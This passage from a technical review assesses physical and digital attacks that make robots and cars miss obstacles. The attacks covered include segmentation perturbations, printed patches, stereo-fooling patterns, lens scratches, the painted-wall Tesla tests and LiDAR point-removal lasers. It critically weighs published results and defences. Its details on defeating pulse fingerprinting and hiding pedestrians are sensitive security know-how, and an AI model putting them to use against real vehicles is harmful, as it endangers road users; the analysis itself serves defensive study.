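The attack lowered SegFormer's score by 0.094. Adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data, recovered about half of this, and adding the team's own loss term raised the recovery to 83%. The team reasoned that a small disturbance in the pixels grows as it passes through the network's layers, so correcting only the final output acts too late. The new term therefore penalises differences between the hidden layers' outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. The total loss is $L + \lambda\, l_h$, where $l_h$ is the new term and $\lambda$ its weight. Weights up to 1 helped, but at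 10 performance fell sharply. The team attributes the fall to over-smoothing, which is plausible because a network can always reduce this term by responding less to every image.

The attack spread free space into walls and obstacles and also erased free floor. In the team's example images, adversarial training alone restored part of the erased floor, and the combined method was better at removing false free space. The second improvement would be more valuable for a robot, but the only evidence for it is a handful of pictures, because mIoU doesn't separate the two errors.

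The combined method still failed on chairs with thin legs. According to the team, such chairs look much like free space, and the undefended model also did badly on the unattacked image. Training against attacks can't be expected to fix an error that the model makes even without an attack. Shrinking the images from 640 by 480 pixels to 224 by 224 may have contributed to the error, since it reduces a chair leg six pixels wide to about two.

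The team attacked only stored images and did not drive the robot during an attack, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would have hit anything or whether its laser would have stopped it first.

The defended scores may also be too high. The paper gives the attack's limit but not its number of steps, and doesn't state whether the team recomputed the attack against each defended model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, always reached a similar loss, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. But their evidence came from image classification. For segmentation, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) ran ten attacks and found that the combination was often much stronger than any single attack, and that different attacks worked best on ordinary and robust models. *Towards Reliable Evaluation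 and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) combines three attacks for the same reason. The 0.865 is therefore best read as an upper bound on how well the defended SegFormer would do against the worst perturbation within the limit.

The damage also depends on the network and on how the attack limits its changes to the image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024) trained two networks, U-Net and LinkNet, on 794 images of forest and other off-road terrain. Both scored an IoU of 0.69 on clean validation images. On test images under PGD, U-Net fell to 0.48 when the attack limited the overall size of the change and to 0.39 when it limited the change to each pixel value separately. LinkNet fell only to 0.60 and 0.58. U-Net remained vulnerable to the second version of the attack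 after being trained against the first.

### One perturbation for every frame

A perturbation that works on one frame may fail on the next, once the robot has moved. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) considers a camera running at 20 frames a second, which would leave an attacker 50 milliseconds to compute each new perturbation. An attacker can avoid this time limit with a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern computed in advance and added to every image.

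Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, used this method to erase pedestrians from a network's segmentation of street scenes. Their target kept the network's original output but gave each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. The legs of somebody standing in the road would mostly become road, while the head might become building. Relabelling the legs is enough to create false free space. If a car's camera is 1.5 metres above the ground and the lowest 75 centimetres of a pedestrian 20 metres away are labelled as road, the road appears to continue to 40 metres.

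The team averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images and limited the perturbation to 10 of the 255 brightness steps, which a person would notice only on closer inspection. Pedestrians fill a small part of most images, so the unweighted loss mainly rewarded preserving the background labels, and the perturbation hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. Giving pedestrian pixels nearly all the weight raised this to 92% on images not used to compute the perturbation, but the share of background pixels that kept their intended label fell from 96% to 86%.

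Those averages don't show whether a car would brake. The remaining 8% of pedestrian pixels might be enough to stop it if they lie where the feet meet the road, and the errors in the background might create false obstacles. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the patchy output would probably become suspicious. Perturbations tailored to a single image did much better, removing the pedestrians and preserving the background almost perfectly. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks* also describes attacks that removed pedestrians or cars and left the other classes intact, an error that an operator checking the output for obvious nonsense would not notice.

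On a second set of street images, Metzen and colleagues' pattern still hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. It is less clear whether the pattern would work on another network, because the team tested transfer with a different pattern, one that makes the original network output the same fixed street scene for every image. When they added that pattern to PSPNet's input, the output's IoU with the correct labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the fixed scene was only 9.5%. The attack made PSPNet's output mostly wrong but didn't control what it showed, as an attacker would need to do to create false free space in a chosen place.

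The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its network, FCN-8s, reached only 64.8% IoU on clean images and the attacker would have to edit every frame inside the vehicle. An attacker with that much access could replay old footage of an empty road instead.

An attacker can corrupt camera images with electromagnetic signals, without access to the software. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) found that these signals caused errors in drivable-area segmentation. In some cases the network marked an oncoming lane as drivable, and in others it missed much of the real drivable area. The model tended to return towards its original behaviour as the signal's intensity rose, so a stronger signal was not always worse.

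### Printed patches

An attacker can use a printed patch without access to the vehicle. To make the patch work across changing views, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which chooses the patch that disrupts detection most on average over many random changes in size, position, brightness and noise. The resulting patch is usually weaker in any single view than one made for that view.

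Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues measured how much of the effect remains as the test becomes more realistic in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). They pasted patches into stored images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, then placed them on billboards in the driving simulator CARLA, and finally printed one. For the simulator, they also made scene-specific patches using the exact positions of the billboard and camera. The table gives the mIoU of one network, BiSeNet. The random patch is the baseline because any patch covers part of the scene.

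| Test | Random patch | Fixed-view patch | EOT patch | Scene-specific patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images, patch covering 8.6% of the image | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Simulator, scene 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Simulator, scene 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Simulator, scene 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The fixed-view patch nearly destroyed the segmentation of stored images but had almost no effect on a simulated billboard. Size explains part of the difference, because a roadside billboard usually fills less of the view than a patch pasted into the middle of the image. But the scene-specific patches were also weak, even though the simulated billboards measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres. Across three networks and three scenes, these patches lowered mIoU by 0.13 in two cases and by at most 0.06 in the other seven.

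The team printed the patch as a 1 by 2 metre poster and tested it on a network called ICNet. The poster changed the labels over a significant area around it but not in distant parts of the image, and the effect weakened with distance from the camera. A poster twice as far away covers only a quarter as many pixels. The team presents the results as example images and acknowledges that traffic, weather and printing costs limited the test. They conclude that the practical relevance of such attacks is questionable, which is reasonable for these patches and networks.

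These attacks were also designed to cause any error, not specifically a "road" label, so they can just as well create a false obstacle. In one example from *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025), a patch made the network label part of the road as sidewalk, which would make a planner brake or steer. A low mIoU in these studies therefore measures how badly a patch disrupts the segmentation, and is only indirect evidence that an attacker could use the patch to hide an obstacle.

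### Why the effect often stays near the patch

A convolutional network computes each output from a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. This region is 3 pixels wide after one 3-by-3 convolution and 21 pixels wide after ten in a row. Real networks also shrink the image between layers, which widens the receptive field considerably, but nearby pixels still tend to affect the output most.

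In the linear example, a patch covering 1.9% of the image affects 190 of the 10,000 inputs, and it can change them far more than an invisible perturbation could. If each moves by 0.5, the score shifts by 0.95, almost as much as before. But this assumes that the score depends on every input in the patch. If a distant pixel's score depends on only a tenth of them, the shift is 0.095, too little to overcome the chair's lead of 0.6.

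Transformers don't have this protection, because their attention mechanism links distant parts of the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, compared 15 segmentation models by altering a small square in the centre of an image and measuring accuracy outside it. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels, SegFormer's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.25 when each pixel value could change by up to 16 out of 255, and to 0.17 when it could change by up to 32. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone, which is mainly convolutional, lost much less accuracy. PSPNet, a convolutional network that also pools information from the whole image, lost a lot of accuracy with a square of 200 by 200 pixels.

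The SegFormer figures combine three attacks that the team ran in turn on the same square. Each attack targeted pixels that the earlier ones had failed to change, and a pixel counted as wrong if any of the three made SegFormer misclassify it. This is a sensible way to look for weak points, but no single altered image produced the figures, and a camera receives one image at a time. In a related test with a larger square, one attack removed about 60% of SegFormer's accuracy outside the square, and five attacks together removed about 95%. The perturbations were also digital, so the results show how far an error can spread through the network but don't show that a poster would cause it.

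SegFormer was among the best models when the local damage was natural. With severe random noise over half the image, one version correctly labelled 77.7% of the pixels in the clean half, compared with 52.8% for PIDNet-S, a small convolutional network. Tests with snow or a dirty lens could therefore lead a developer to choose a transformer such as SegFormer, the type of network most vulnerable to deliberate local changes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that transformer-based segmentation has become mainstream in automated driving and calls its robustness an open problem.

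### Why a patch often fails on another model

A black-box patch made on a substitute model has to transfer, meaning it must also work on the robot's network. In the linear example, the attacker pushes each input according to the sign of its weight. If a second model has weights of the same size but only 60% of the signs match, the pushes partly cancel and the shift is 0.2 instead of 1. If only half match, the shift is zero.

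Shekhar and colleagues found that adversarial patches barely transferred between networks. They trained one patch for each of seven networks and tested every patch on every network. Each patch was placed in the centre of the image and covered 1.9% of its area. Under its own patch, the convolutional network PIDNet-L fell from an mIoU of 0.900 to 0.791, and SegFormer fell from 0.812 to 0.449. But no patch lowered the mIoU of any other network by more than 0.003 compared with a random patch, even when the two networks were larger and smaller versions of the same design.

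Later results are less reassuring. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes a patch with switchable goals, reports success rates of 47–60% when a patch made for one transformer, SegFormer or SETR, was used against the other. The rates were 19–39% for transfers between either transformer and the convolutional DeepLabV3.

An attacker can also optimise one patch on several networks at once. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a patch first on SegFormer and then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, with an extra term that favours changes that work on both. The patch lowered the mIoU of PIDNet-L, which was not used in training, from 0.900 to 0.753. That is a bigger drop than Shekhar and colleagues caused on PIDNet-L with a patch trained specifically for it. The *OmniPatch* patch also lowered the mIoU of two networks from another family, BiSeNetV1 by 0.065 and BiSeNetV2 by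 0.081.

Joint training may not explain all of the improvement over the older patch. Aggarwal and colleagues placed their patch where SegFormer's predictions were least certain, usually near poles, and found in their own tests that this was more effective than placing it in the centre of the image. Their scores for the older patch match those Shekhar and colleagues published for a patch in the centre, so the comparison combines the effects of a better pattern and a better position. Aggarwal and colleagues tested their patch only on stored images, and describe its pattern as conspicuous.

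## How can a surface be made to look farther away than it is?

An attacker can make the space a chair occupies look free even if the segmentation network still labels the chair correctly. If the depth estimate puts the chair at 20 metres instead of 5, the mapping software marks a cell 20 metres away as occupied and clears every cell between the camera and that cell, including those the chair stands in.

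### Distance from one camera

A single image doesn't determine distance. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a chair one metre tall and five metres away covers 200 pixel rows, and so does an object four metres tall and 20 metres away. Monocular depth networks, which estimate a distance for every pixel of one image, therefore rely on visual cues they learned in training. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists object boundaries, shading, highlights, silhouettes and the way objects meet the ground among these cues.

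An attacker can change such a cue without moving the object. The gradient methods described earlier also work here, but the attacker uses them to raise the predicted distance of the object's pixels. In earlier experiments cited by He and colleagues, printed patches on a vehicle caused average depth errors of more than 6 metres in driving video, and textures covering a vehicle caused errors of more than 10 metres. Another attack used a patch on the road, disguised as a road marking, to exploit the networks' heavy reliance on the road surface.

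### Distance from two cameras

Two cameras replace most of this guesswork with geometry. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.12 metres apart, the earlier formula for distance from disparity, $Z = fB/d$, becomes

$$Z = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.12}{d} = \frac{120}{d}\ \text{metres}.$$

A correct match at a disparity of 24 pixels places the surface 5 metres away. If the software instead selects a false match at 6 pixels, the surface appears to be 20 metres away, and the 15 metres behind it appear to be free space. An equally large error in the other direction, to 42 pixels, would make the surface appear only 2.1 metres closer. The estimated distance approaches infinity as the disparity approaches zero.

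Stereo software compares a small area of the left image with candidates along the same row of the right image. It scores each candidate, smooths the scores using neighbouring pixels and picks a disparity. This works badly on repeating patterns. If a pattern repeats every 18 pixels, a surface 5 metres away with a true disparity of 24 pixels matches equally well at 6 and 42. Driving closer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the disparity and the pattern's spacing in the image grow in proportion. At 2.5 metres, the true disparity is 48 pixels and the false one is 12, which puts the surface at 10 metres, still four times its true distance.

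### Patterns that mislead stereo cameras

A repeating pattern alone is a weak attack when it covers only a small part of the image. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a patch with a plain repeating texture 7 metres away in images from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded with stereo cameras. RAFT-Stereo, a neural stereo network, estimated its distance at 7.1 metres. This is probably because the edges of the patch don't repeat, so the network can match them correctly and extend the result to the rest of the patch.

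The team then left regular gaps between the repeated pieces of texture. Gaps in one direction raised the estimated distance to 7.2 metres, gaps in the other to 12.7, and a grid of gaps to 14.1. The effect was weaker at close range, so the final method optimises the texture and gaps together to push the predicted disparity towards zero. The patch measured about 0.9 by 1.3 metres and stood 5 metres from the camera in simulation.

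Xing and colleagues counted a pixel as a success only if its disparity was both wrong and close to zero, so the score measures the error that creates false free space. The patch succeeded on 55% of pixels with the network PSMNet, 92% with STTR and 97% with DeepPruner. Two earlier attacks scored between 2% and 8% across five networks, but the team acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair because neither was designed as a patch. In the team's example images, a patch optimised on PSMNet also worked on the other four networks.

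The printed patch still made the board behind it look farther away, but by less than in the digital test. Xing and colleagues lacked a stereo colour camera, so they photographed the scene with an iPhone, moving it by hand between the left and right images. They attribute the weaker effect to changes in lighting and to this imprecise procedure. The second cause is plausible because software in the digital test placed the patch at exactly the calculated position in each image. If a phone with a 1,000-pixel focal length tilts by a tenth of a degree between shots, the whole image moves by 1.7 pixels, and the optimised pattern no longer lines up as it did in the simulation.

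A stereo camera with two fixed sensors avoids this problem, so the team tried the patch on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera. The patch disrupted that camera's depth estimate too, including when the team rotated it. This is the most relevant result for indoor robots, but the team presents only example depth images, which don't establish how often the attack works or how far away the surface appears.

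### Searching for a pattern

In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) first tested how well gradient-optimised patches transfer between nine stereo networks. They required the same patch to appear in both images at geometrically consistent positions, as a real object would. The patches transferred poorly. Even with the best of four methods, the patch disturbed the depth estimates for fewer than 10% of the pixels it covered in 61 of the 72 network pairings.

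Their alternative, PatchHunter, searches about 44,000 combinations of visual attributes rather than optimising individual pixels. The nine attributes include shape, colour, texture, blur, repetition and cut-out holes. A reinforcement-learning program tries a combination, measures the resulting depth error and uses that error to choose the next one. The attack is black-box because it needs only the network's outputs.

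On KITTI, the best pattern for each network disturbed between 62% and 90% of the patch's pixels. The patterns also transferred much better, and more than half of the patch was wrong in 60% of the pairings. Five of the nine patterns have all three of dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, although the team says that every pattern does. Removing any one of these features weakened the attack in follow-up tests on three networks. Holes probably help because the background is visible through them, so the true distance jumps back and forth within a small area, while stereo methods rely on neighbouring pixels lying at similar distances.

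In the CARLA simulator, the patterns disturbed 41–76% of the patch on average as a vehicle approached from 10 metres to 2. For the physical test, the team drove a ground vehicle with industrial stereo cameras towards two printed patches of about one square metre. One patch was made with PatchHunter and the other by gradient optimisation. The table shows the share of each patch's pixels with a wrong disparity.

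| Distance to the patch | Gradient-optimised patch | PatchHunter patch |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 m | 8% | 22% |
| 6–8 m | 4% | 37% |
| 4–6 m | 7% | 67% |
| 2–4 m | 44% | 91% |

These percentages overstate how much false free space the patch creates. Liu and colleagues count a disparity as wrong if it is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%, in either direction. With the example camera above, an estimate of 5.8 metres or 4.4 metres for a surface at 5 metres counts as wrong. The first error moves the obstacle back by less than a metre, and the second makes the robot more cautious.

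At 8–10 metres, most of the patch still had roughly the right estimated depth, so an approaching robot would probably detect the obstacle before the attack took full effect. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, which needs about 1.6 metres to stop, would have several seconds to react. However, an occupancy grid with the limits described earlier clears an obstacle after nine "free" readings, so a later run of too-distant estimates could erase it. The team evaluated the depth maps but did not test whether a planner using them would have braked.

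### Changing the camera instead of the scene

Some attacks interfere with the camera's view of an obstacle without altering the obstacle itself. An early example, DoubleStar (2022), targets the stereo obstacle avoidance that drones use. According to Liu and colleagues, it projects different light into the two cameras, so that the software matches glare that does not correspond to one real point. The attacker has to keep the light on the cameras throughout, and the attack works reliably only in dim surroundings.

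Once a scratch is in place, the attacker does not have to be nearby. He and colleagues studied scratches on a lens or its protective cover, which look like ordinary wear and are too out of focus to appear as lines in the image. But when a headlight or the sun's reflection off a car shines through a scratch, the scratch spreads the light into a streak across the image, which the depth network treats as part of the scene. If the light comes from the car whose distance the network is estimating, the streak also follows that car from frame to frame.

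The team simulated pairs of scratches on 892 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and optimised their position and angle to make a chosen vehicle look closer or farther away. The "farther" scratches added 5% to 36% to the distance estimated by three monocular networks, depending on the network and the time of day. These scratches kept 32% to 90% of that effect on vehicles and scenes that the team had not used to design them, provided the vehicle appeared at a similar distance and angle.

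For the physical test, the team mounted two cameras one above the other, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover, and had an SUV drive towards them. In the strongest case, the estimated distance to the SUV was about 20 metres from the clean camera and about 26 metres from the scratched one. Both figures are network estimates because the team had no LiDAR to measure the true distance. When the SUV's lights were off at night, the scratched cover changed the estimates by less than 2% on average, so the attack depended on the lights.

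A 6-metre error can delay braking, even though it doesn't hide the vehicle. With the delay and deceleration used earlier, a car travelling at 54 km/h needs 26 metres to stop. If it starts to react when the vehicle appears to be 26 metres away but is really 20 metres away, it hits the vehicle at about 31 km/h. A car that leaves a wide enough margin would stop in time.

The attacker also has limited control over the direction of the error. The same monocular network that placed the approaching SUV too far away in daylight placed it too close at night, and by a larger margin. When the team scratched the cover of one camera in a RealSense stereo pair, a surface 21 metres away appeared as a solid obstacle about 2 metres away, even though the second camera was clean. The SUV could also go undetected. With headlights pointing straight at the cameras, a 3D object detector missed it in every frame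 from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one.

An attacker has to reach the camera to scratch it, which limits the attack to vehicles left unattended or serviced by an untrustworthy workshop. He et al. did not test cameras mounted behind a windscreen, where the glass is farther from the lens and the streak could look different.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested a much simpler deception, a foam wall printed with a picture of the road ahead. A Tesla Model Y with Autopilot on hit the wall at 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. A Lexus prototype with LiDAR stopped in front of it. The picture didn't affect the LiDAR, because the foam reflected its pulses like any other wall.

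The Tesla's brakes and pedestrian detection were working. The Car Guide's *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reports that the same car stopped for a dummy standing or moving in the road in clear conditions, though not in fog or heavy rain. The failure at the wall therefore seems to have been in the car's perception.

A good picture on a wall can match the real view from one position, but not as the car moves. At 40 mph, a wall 40 metres away grows by nearly 5% in the image in a tenth of a second, while a real hillside 400 metres away grows by less than 0.5%. A car at that speed needs about 36 metres to stop, so a camera system that uses motion well should be able to detect the wall in time.

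Critics of the video objected that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, and PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* adds that the Autopilot version was old. George's *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (2025) reports that Luminar, whose LiDAR was on the Lexus, promoted the video, and that Rober appeared to have combined several takes. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) quotes a viewer who noticed that Autopilot came on at 39 mph in the video but at 42 mph, and much closer to the wall, in the crash footage. This objection is serious because a system that takes over late has less time to detect anything.

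Critics also complained that Autopilot had switched off before the crash. Rober replied that it disengaged 17 frames before impact while his feet were off the pedals (Tangermann, in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*). Even at 24 frames a second, 17 frames last only 0.7 seconds, and the car travels about 13 metres in that time. It was already too late to stop, so the disengagement doesn't explain why the car hadn't braked earlier.

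Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test with FSD later that month. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer never detected the wall, so Paul had to brake on every run. A Cybertruck with Hardware 4 stopped by itself every time. The cars also ran different versions of FSD, 12.5.4.2 on the Model Y and 13.2.8 on the Cybertruck, according to CBT News. The Cybertruck drove in fading light, which made the wall stand out more, and the wall was less convincing than Rober's (PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025)).

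Another test compared two Model Ys, so the vehicle type was the same. The 2022 car with Hardware 3 failed three times, and on the last run the testers let it drive through the wall. The 2024 car with Hardware 4 stopped each time, according to Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test*. That article credits its picture to Paul, so the test may not be an independent replication.

The tests are good evidence that FSD on Hardware 3 could miss a wall like this, because one genuine failure shows that failure is possible. They are also evidence against the claim that cameras can never detect such a wall. But they can't establish how reliable the newer cars are. Even if the runs were independent, a car that stopped for the wall only 37% of the time would have a 5% chance of stopping in all three, and runs with the same wall on the same day are not independent.

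The tests don't show what caused the improvement, because Tesla's newer cars had better cameras, a faster computer and newer software. They also don't show whether the older cars placed the wall too far away or labelled it as road. Tesla's software has changed since the 2025 runs, so they are weak evidence about how a current Tesla would respond to the wall. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that FSD had reached version 14.3.7 by August 2026.

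## How can a LiDAR be made to miss an obstacle?

The picture on Mark Rober's foam wall did not fool the Lexus's LiDAR. To hide an obstacle from a LiDAR, an attacker has to interfere with its pulses, its electronics or the software that interprets the points. Researchers have used lasers, mirrors and electromagnetic signals to hide pedestrians, traffic cones and cars.

### Lost returns, false ground and missed objects

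An obstacle can disappear in three ways, with different effects on the map. The LiDAR may lose the true returns, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. It may instead receive plausible false returns, such as points on ground that seems to continue behind the obstacle. Or the obstacle's points may all remain in the point cloud, but the object detector may fail to recognise the obstacle.

If a chair's returns are simply missing, no ray passes through its cell, so a chair already in the occupancy grid stays there. If the robot has never measured the chair, its space stays unknown, which is dangerous if the planner treats unknown space as free.

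False ground is worse than missing data because the LiDAR reports floor beyond the chair, and nine such scans clear even a cell that has reached the 0.97 limit. Since no data are missing, a rule that treats missing data cautiously doesn't help.

If only the detector fails, the chair's points still mark its grid cell as occupied, so the failure is dangerous mainly when the planner relies on the detector's list of objects instead of the grid. *OBJVanish* (2025) attacks the detector by generating 3D shapes that LiDAR detectors miss, and notes that earlier methods that altered individual points rarely made an object disappear completely. Relying on a detector also makes lost returns more dangerous, because many detectors work from the latest scan and have no record of a cell that was occupied a second ago.

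Glass, mirrors and infrared-absorbing fabric can prevent a LiDAR return, as *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a missing return does not necessarily mean open space.

### Making the LiDAR discard its own returns

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) removed true returns by exploiting two ordinary filtering rules. When one pulse produces several echoes, many spinning LiDARs keep only the strongest by default, on the assumption that it comes from a nearby object. The LiDAR or the driving software also deletes points very close to the sensor, usually within a metre, because they often come from rain or the vehicle's own roof. The attacker's laser sends a strong false echo that seems to come from within this range. The LiDAR keeps the false echo and drops the true one, and a filter then deletes the false one too.

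The team put a LiDAR on a car and drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone five metres ahead. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. On a small household robot moving towards a pedestrian at 0.1 metres per second, the figures were 95.9% and 85.4%. The team attributes the remaining points to imprecise aiming.

Removing 90% of an obstacle's points may be enough to fool a detector but not a grid, because detectors need more evidence, while even one remaining point could mark a grid cell as occupied. In an indoor test, a cone four metres away returned about 70 points, so removing 90% would leave seven. In a simulation of the attack on 100 pedestrians in recorded street scans, the attack had to be 8 degrees wide to remove all the points. The detector PointPillars missed the pedestrians at 2 degrees, and the detector in Apollo,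 Baidu's open-source driving software, missed them at 3.

The treatment of missing returns then decides whether the cone stays in the map. Suppose the surviving points mark the cone's cell in the 16.4% of scans where removal is incomplete, and the other scans contain nothing. If missing returns don't clear cells, the cell receives only "occupied" readings and the cone stays. If the software counts each missing return as a clear path, the cell's log-odds change on average by

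$$0.164 \times 0.85 - 0.836 \times 0.41 \approx -0.20$$

per scan. A cell at the upper limit of 3.48 then falls to zero in about 17 scans, or 1.7 seconds at ten scans a second. The car in the test would have needed 3.6 seconds to reach the cone.

Adding a camera doesn't necessarily help. The team also simulated the attack on a fusion method from Autoware, another open-source driving system, which confirms an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half. Although the camera images were unaltered, the detection rate for pedestrians fell from 63% to zero once the attack was 6 degrees wide. Requiring two sensors to agree causes a system to miss more obstacles, and this is an extreme case.

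In a driving simulator, Cao and colleagues found that hiding an obstacle from the LiDAR could cause a collision even if the obstacle reappeared before the vehicle reached it. The vehicle kept accelerating towards its set speed of 32 km/h instead of slowing down, so it needed more distance to stop once the obstacle reappeared. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every LiDAR point in the targeted region.

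The physical attack removes the ground and background along with the obstacle, which leaves a conspicuous gap. Cao and colleagues could detect the attack by looking for directions missing from the scan. The attacker also has to know when the LiDAR will fire, and many newer models randomize their timing.

### A pedestrian and a car at 60 km/h

Random timing doesn't stop a cruder attack called high-frequency removal, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested on a fast-moving car in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The attacker sends far more pulses than the LiDAR fires, so a false pulse nearly always arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo. If the false pulse is stronger than the true echo, the LiDAR uses the false arrival time and reports a more or less random distance. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*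 (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, with no structure that software could use to recover the original scene.

"Removal" is therefore a slightly misleading name. If the false distances were spread evenly between zero and 100 metres, about 80% of them would lie beyond a pedestrian standing at 20 metres, and their rays would mark the pedestrian's cells as free. The other 20% would appear as false obstacles on the road between the sensor and the pedestrian. A planner that treated every point as an obstacle would brake, so this attack creates false free space mainly in systems that ignore isolated points.

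Sato and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road, four times at each of six speeds. A pedestrian stood two metres outside the lane, and the attack began when the car was up to 110 metres away. When the car travelled at 60 km/h with a Livox Horizon LiDAR, the detector missed the pedestrian every time at 30 to 70 metres and 96% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. Without the attack, it detected the pedestrian every time at 10 to 40 metres.

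The team stresses the 20-metre mark because it is the braking distance at 60 km/h, but that figure leaves out reaction time. Given the full stopping distance of 31 metres worked out earlier, a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it reached them. The 96% is also based on little data. At ten scans a second, four runs through a 10-metre stretch produce only about 24 scans, so 96% would mean the car detected the pedestrian in just one of them. By then the car was already within its stopping distance, so braking could only have made the impact less severe.

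### How pulse fingerprinting helps

Manufacturers introduced pulse fingerprinting to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another. Sato and colleagues found that two LiDAR models with this feature send a pair of pulses for each measurement and keep changing the interval between the two pulses. The LiDAR can then reject echoes whose interval doesn't match.

A rapid stream of false pulses can still match by chance. If the LiDAR tolerates a timing error of $\tau$ and the false pulses arrive at intervals of $T$, the team's model gives the chance of a match as

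$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{T}\right).$$

If the attacker's pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, a false echo gets through in about one measurement in ten. Firing faster raises that chance, but it also heats the attacker's laser and weakens its pulses, and a false pulse weaker than the true echo has no effect.

The team got around this with an adaptive attack that fires rapidly only while the LiDAR is scanning the target and lets the laser cool the rest of the time. In stationary tests on two fingerprinted LiDARs, the older attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target region. The adaptive one removed all of them on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the Hesai XT32. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, bases its simulated removals on this method.

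Fingerprinting still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to know roughly where the LiDAR is pointing and can hide only a limited region. Widening the target region on the XT32 from 20 to 60 degrees reduced the share of points removed from 96% to 38%. On the road, the attack equipment sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so didn't fire. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian; the attacks were carried out at 60 km/h.

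| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, high-frequency attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

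The AT128 results are hard to interpret at close range. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect. The team also used a different detector for each LiDAR, and the one paired with the AT128 was clearly worse at finding this pedestrian, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between the two LiDARs is due to fingerprinting. The adaptive attack's success beyond 40 metres is more convincing, because the detector usually found the pedestrian at those distances without an attack.

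Fingerprinting also varies in quality. The older attack removed the whole target region on a third fingerprinted model, the Livox Mid-360. A more complex code would be harder to match, but Sato and colleagues point out that it would need more pulses, and eye safety limits the total laser power.

### The crash into a mock car

A person was driving in the 60 km/h tests, so the missed detections had no effect on the car's motion. For a closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues used a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware and put an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV in its path. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of the mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h under the high-frequency attack.

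The low speed makes aiming easier, but it also requires the attack to last until the vehicle is very close. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for a car, a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop in less than a metre. The mock car must therefore have stayed hidden, or the software must have failed to react to it, until just before impact.

This is the strongest evidence that removing LiDAR points with a laser can cause a collision, but it applies to a vehicle that had an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern and whose obstacle detection grouped nearby points into objects without checking them against a camera. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, also treats a collision as a possible result of removing points when the vehicle relies mainly on LiDAR in combining its sensor data.

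### Mirrors that reflect empty ground

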